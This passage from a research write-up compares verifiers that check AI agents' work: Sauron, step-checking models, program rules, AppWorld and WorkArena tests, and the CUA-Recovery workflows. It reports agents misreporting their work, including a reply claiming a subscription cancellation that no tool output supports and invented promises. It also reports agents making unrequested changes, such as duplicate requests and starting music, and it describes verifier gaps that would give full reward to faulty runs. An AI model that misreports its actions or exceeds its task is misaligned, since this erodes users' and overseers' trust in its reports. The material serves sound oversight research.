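| Archipelago | Reply and changes to the state | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Autorubric | Reply | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |

A program that always answered "true" would score 0.08, because it would get full marks for the one kind of edit where "true" is right for both versions and zero for the other twelve. In their usual form, Gandalf and Archipelago scored barely higher. This isn't surprising, since many of the edits change nothing outside the transcript.

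Sanayei and colleagues developed Sauron, a system in which a model searches the transcript and the stored data with small queries and proposes facts, each with its location. A program then retrieves the passage from that location. If the fact is exact, such as a stored value, the program compares it directly with the passage. If the fact needs interpretation, a separate model call receives only the fact and the passage, and decides whether the passage supports the fact. Sauron accepts a verdict only if facts that passed one of these checks support it.

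Access to the transcript improved Sauron's results more than checking facts did. On a smaller set of 860 verdicts, Sauron had an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of failures that a verifier finds with the share of its objections that are right. Removing the transcript lowered the score by 0.15, and removing the check on proposed facts lowered it by 0.03. Replacing the program's direct comparisons with model calls made no difference, because the program compared few facts directly and the model handled those well.

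### When the transcript and the final state disagree

A transcript can mislead a verifier that has nothing to compare it with. In one kind of edit, a tool reports that it has saved a value, but the stored data does not contain it. Sauron scored 1.00 on these pairs, and so did Archipelago, which examines the stored data. Gandalf and Autorubric, which had the full transcript, scored −0.10 and −0.20.

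Autorubric scored −0.94 on another kind of edit, in which the stored value differs from the one the agent reported, probably because it declined to answer. The scoring counts a missing verdict as an error for both the control and the faulty version, so a verifier that never answered would score −1. A verifier could also score this low by flagging nearly all the controls and hardly any of the faulty versions, but Autorubric cannot see the stored data, so it presumably received almost the same input for both and could not have told them apart so consistently. Declining is a sensible response to missing evidence, and if this kind of edit counted as zero, Autorubric's overall score would rise from 0.71 to about 0.78.

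The verifiers differed much less on ordinary work. Sanayei and colleagues compared them with human judgements on 2,586 criteria. Sauron disagreed with the human judgement on 65, and Gandalf, without the transcript, on 121. Nearly all of Sauron's disagreements were about how to read the criterion. For instance, one criterion required a billing date of May 22, 2026, and the agent's report gave only "May 22". Sauron rejected this, although people accepted it.

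Faults that agents made on their own were harder to find than the planted ones. TRAIL is a collection of 148 transcripts in which people have marked the errors. On average, Sauron located 73% of the marked errors in question-answering transcripts and 43% in programming transcripts. It got both the location and the type right for 44% and 10%, respectively. The task was also harder than judging a planted fault, because Sauron had no final state to examine and had to search each transcript for 21 types of error.

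### Judging the reply or the steps

Mohammadi's simulated support desk shows more directly what a verifier misses when it sees only the agent's reported outcome, because the same model judged both the replies and the steps. In August 2026, five verifiers each judged all 400 transcripts.

| Verifier | Faults detected | Clean runs rejected | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight program rules | 67% | 0% | 0.60 |
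| Model with 14 billion parameters, reply only | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| The same model, told to check every step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Majority of three such step checks | 84% | 1% | 0.81 |
| Model with 8 billion parameters, told to check every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

The paired difference is the detection rate minus the false rejection rate, calculated over the 251 faults whose clean run was also in the set. By this measure, the smallest model's verdicts did not help distinguish faulty transcripts from clean ones, because it rejected 397 of the 400 transcripts. Its explanations were more informative, since it named the right step for 222 of the 297 faults it detected.

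The model that read only the reply rejected 84% of the runs in which the fault led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation, and 45% of those in which the outcome was still correct. It also rejected many of the same runs without the fault, and subtracting those rejections leaves 39 and 5 percentage points. All of that remainder comes from the two kinds of fault that change the reply, stopping too early and adding an invented promise.

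A further test in October separated what the model could see from what it had to do. The table gives the paired difference for the four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged.

| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Shown only the reply | 0 | about 0 |
| Shown every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

When the model saw every step but had to judge only the reply, it still caught all 100 refunds that lacked the eligibility check or had the wrong amount. It caught 32 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the policy for a made-up product code, but only 6 of the 50 in which the agent fetched the order a second time instead of reading the policy. So if agent B asks for A's transcript, B's instructions should also tell it to check the steps.

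Seeing the steps made no measurable difference to whether verifiers caught faults in the reply itself. In one run, the reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no tool output mentioned a subscription. The step-checking verifier checked all six steps, found no problems with them and accepted the run with a stated confidence of 92%.

### Changes that nobody requested

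An agent can complete the requested work and also change something it wasn't asked to change. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, applied mutation testing to two benchmarks whose verifiers are programs. In AppWorld, agents operate simulated everyday apps, and in WorkArena they fill in forms and place orders in ServiceNow, a business system. Abrich took each benchmark's own correct solution and made one change, such as omitting or repeating the last action. A separate check of the stored data then showed whether the change had taken effect.

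AppWorld's verifier rejected all 168 runs with missing or incorrect work. WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93. In the other nine, the omission was harmless because the field Abrich left out already had the right default value.

Duplicates were a different matter. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to request money from each coworker who has not paid for a work dinner. Suppose these are Ana, Ben and Cara, and the agent sends Cara's request twice:

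- Correct run: Ana, Ben, Cara
- Edited run: Ana, Ben, Cara, Cara

AppWorld's tests match new requests to expected ones by receiver, so both requests to Cara end up in a single entry and the two runs look the same. The tests also check that the agent has not edited or deleted any older request, but they don't count the new ones.

Abrich repeated the last write in 48 tasks, and 39 of the edited runs passed. In 33 of these, the repeated call added nothing that the app counts, so those passes are not evidence of a fault in the tests. The other six contained real duplicates, in three versions of the dinner task and three versions of a task that adds songs to a queue. The repeat had an effect in only 15 of the 48 tasks, so the tests missed six of 15 real duplicates. These misses came from two of the five task templates in which the repeat had an effect.

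One extra line for each of the two templates fixed this. For the dinner, the tests now require exactly one new request for each coworker who still owes money. For the songs, the queue must grow by exactly the requested number. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. They also accepted 13 earlier runs by real agents that had passed the original tests. In one of those runs, the agent had also started playing music, which nobody had requested and the count does not check.

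Programmers use the term *frame condition* for the requirement that everything else stay the same. WorkArena tries to enforce it with a script in the web page that sets a flag if the agent changes a field outside the task. The flag exists only in that page, and submitting the form loads a new page, so a verifier that runs after the submission finds no flag. The verifier accepted all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. Those runs cover 12 fields on two forms, and another 48 planned pairs produced no usable evidence.

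The benchmark's usual software calls the verifier after every step, so Abrich also tested it that way. The verifier then caught extra fields that the agent filled in first and drop-down menus that it changed last. It still accepted all eight runs in which the agent filled in an extra text field, or a link to another record, just before submitting, probably because the page registers a change to such a field only when the user leaves the field. The fix was to store the flag outside the page, where it survives the submission.

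Abrich designed the edits after reading the verifiers' code, so the results do not show how common such gaps are. But duplicates do occur in practice, even without replay. In AppWorld's own baseline tests, 29 failed runs contained the same payment request twice. Three published methods train agents with rewards computed from AppWorld's tests, and they would give the run with the duplicate the same full reward as the correct one.

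### Faults that stay hidden

In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied longer jobs on a desktop computer, where a value from one application is used in another. They joined short tasks into workflows and wrote a program that carries out each workflow correctly and records the right value at every step. To test each workflow's checks, they altered one value at a time, for example by shifting a date by a week or leaving out a fee, and ran the workflow with the wrong value. They ran 17,857 of these tests on 417 candidate workflows.

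| What revealed the altered value | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A check at a later step | 4,711 | 26% |
| The final check | 823 | 5% |
| No check, but the output or stored data differed from the correct run | 6,394 | 36% |
| Nothing | 5,929 | 33% |

The 6,394 runs that changed the outcome without failing a check are the most worrying. Hu and colleagues found these faults only because they had the correct run for comparison, which nobody has in ordinary use. The checks caught 46% of the 11,928 alterations that had any visible effect. The remaining third of the alterations are harder to interpret because those runs ended with the same output and stored data as the correct one. Many of these alterations may have been harmless, such as a changed amount that stays below the same limit.

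These figures come from checks that Hu and colleagues had already strengthened. Of the 135 original final checks, 76 used only values computed during the run itself. In one case, an agent counted nine award categories in a document that lists ten, and then ordered nine trophies. A check that compares the order with the agent's count passes, because both are nine. The researchers therefore put the correct value into the check. With neither this change nor the comparison with the correct run, the checks for a typical workflow caught none of the alterations. A check at a handoff misses the same error if B compares A's order with A's own count.

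Hu and colleagues do not break these counts down by the distance between the fault and the check. Their evidence on distance comes from 619 failed runs by six agents. People marked the step with the original mistake, *t*ᵣ, and the first step at which it became visible, *t*ₑ. The median gap, *t*ₑ − *t*ᵣ, was 17 steps. The mistake became visible in 602 of the runs, but in 361 of those it did so only at the last step.

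Distance matters because every step in between can build on the wrong value. The agents also kept only the last 20 screenshots, so an agent might see that a total is wrong when it can no longer see the page it misread.

Hu and colleagues had agents resume their own failed runs between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake, without warning them about it. This is much like handing an agent faulty work from another agent. No agent questioned the earlier work in more than 44% of runs at any distance, and none completed more than 25.5% of the tasks, even with three attempts at each. Noticing the mistake helped only a little: on average, agents passed the final check in 15.6% of the runs where they noticed it and 12.2% of the runs where they didn't.

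Completion rates do not fall steadily with distance from the mistake. GPT 5.5 completed 20.1% of the tasks when it resumed right after the mistake, 25.5% after 20 steps and 18.9% after 25. All four agents that completed any tasks at 20 steps did worse at 25, which fits the loss of the screenshot. But GPT 5.5 had only 69 starting points across all six distances, and Claude Opus 4.8's drop from 7.7% to zero may reflect a single task. The mix of cases also differs between distances, because the later starting points come only from runs that continued long enough after the mistake without revealing it.

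Training can make a receiver more likely to question earlier work. Hu and colleagues trained a small open model on 8,577 successful recoveries and had it take over other agents' failed runs. When it took over from Kimi-K3 right after the mistake, it questioned the earlier work in 25.0% of runs, compared with 13.9% for Kimi-K3 itself.

### What programs and models miss

Mohammadi's study allows a direct comparison of the program rules and the step-checking model, because both judged the same transcripts. There are 50 faults of each kind.

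| Fault | Caught by the rules | Caught by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refund without the eligibility check | 50 | 50 |
| Refund of the wrong amount | 50 | 50 |
| Policy looked up for a made-up product code | 50 | 50 |
| Order fetched again instead of the policy | 0 | 50 |
| Stopping too early | 50 | 48 (44 in the October rerun) |
| Invented promise in the reply | 0 | 9 |

The rules caught every fault of the kinds they covered and none of the others. AppWorld's tests were equally consistent, accepting the duplicate in all three versions of both templates. If either of the two verifiers can reject a run, together they catch 259 of the 300 faults, only two more than the model alone caught in August. The 41 they miss are all invented promises.

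A missing rule is easy to add once the gap is known, but the new rule can be too strict. Mohammadi wrote one that requires tool calls to follow a fixed sequence. It caught all 50 runs in which the agent fetched the order twice and rejected none of the 100 clean runs. When a language model acted as the support agent, however, the rule rejected 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed. Some of the 27 may contain real faults that the original rules could not detect, but an agent can also do the job properly in a different sequence from the script.

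The direction of a model's errors is harder to predict. EvidenceNet's two models accepted every defective dossier, whereas the model that scored completed tasks for Hu and colleagues was too strict. When people checked its verdicts on 80 tasks, they found that it had rejected all 60 they considered failures, but also 5 of the 20 they considered successes. Sauron was also stricter than people in most of the cases where they disagreed.

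Models can also catch invented claims under the right conditions. Sauron scored at least 0.90 on claims about actions that the agent had never taken. But the statement it judged identified the action, whereas Mohammadi's verifier had to find the promise in the reply. A receiver could make the task easier by having a model list every claim in A's reply, then checking each one against the transcript. Mohammadi did not test such a separate check.
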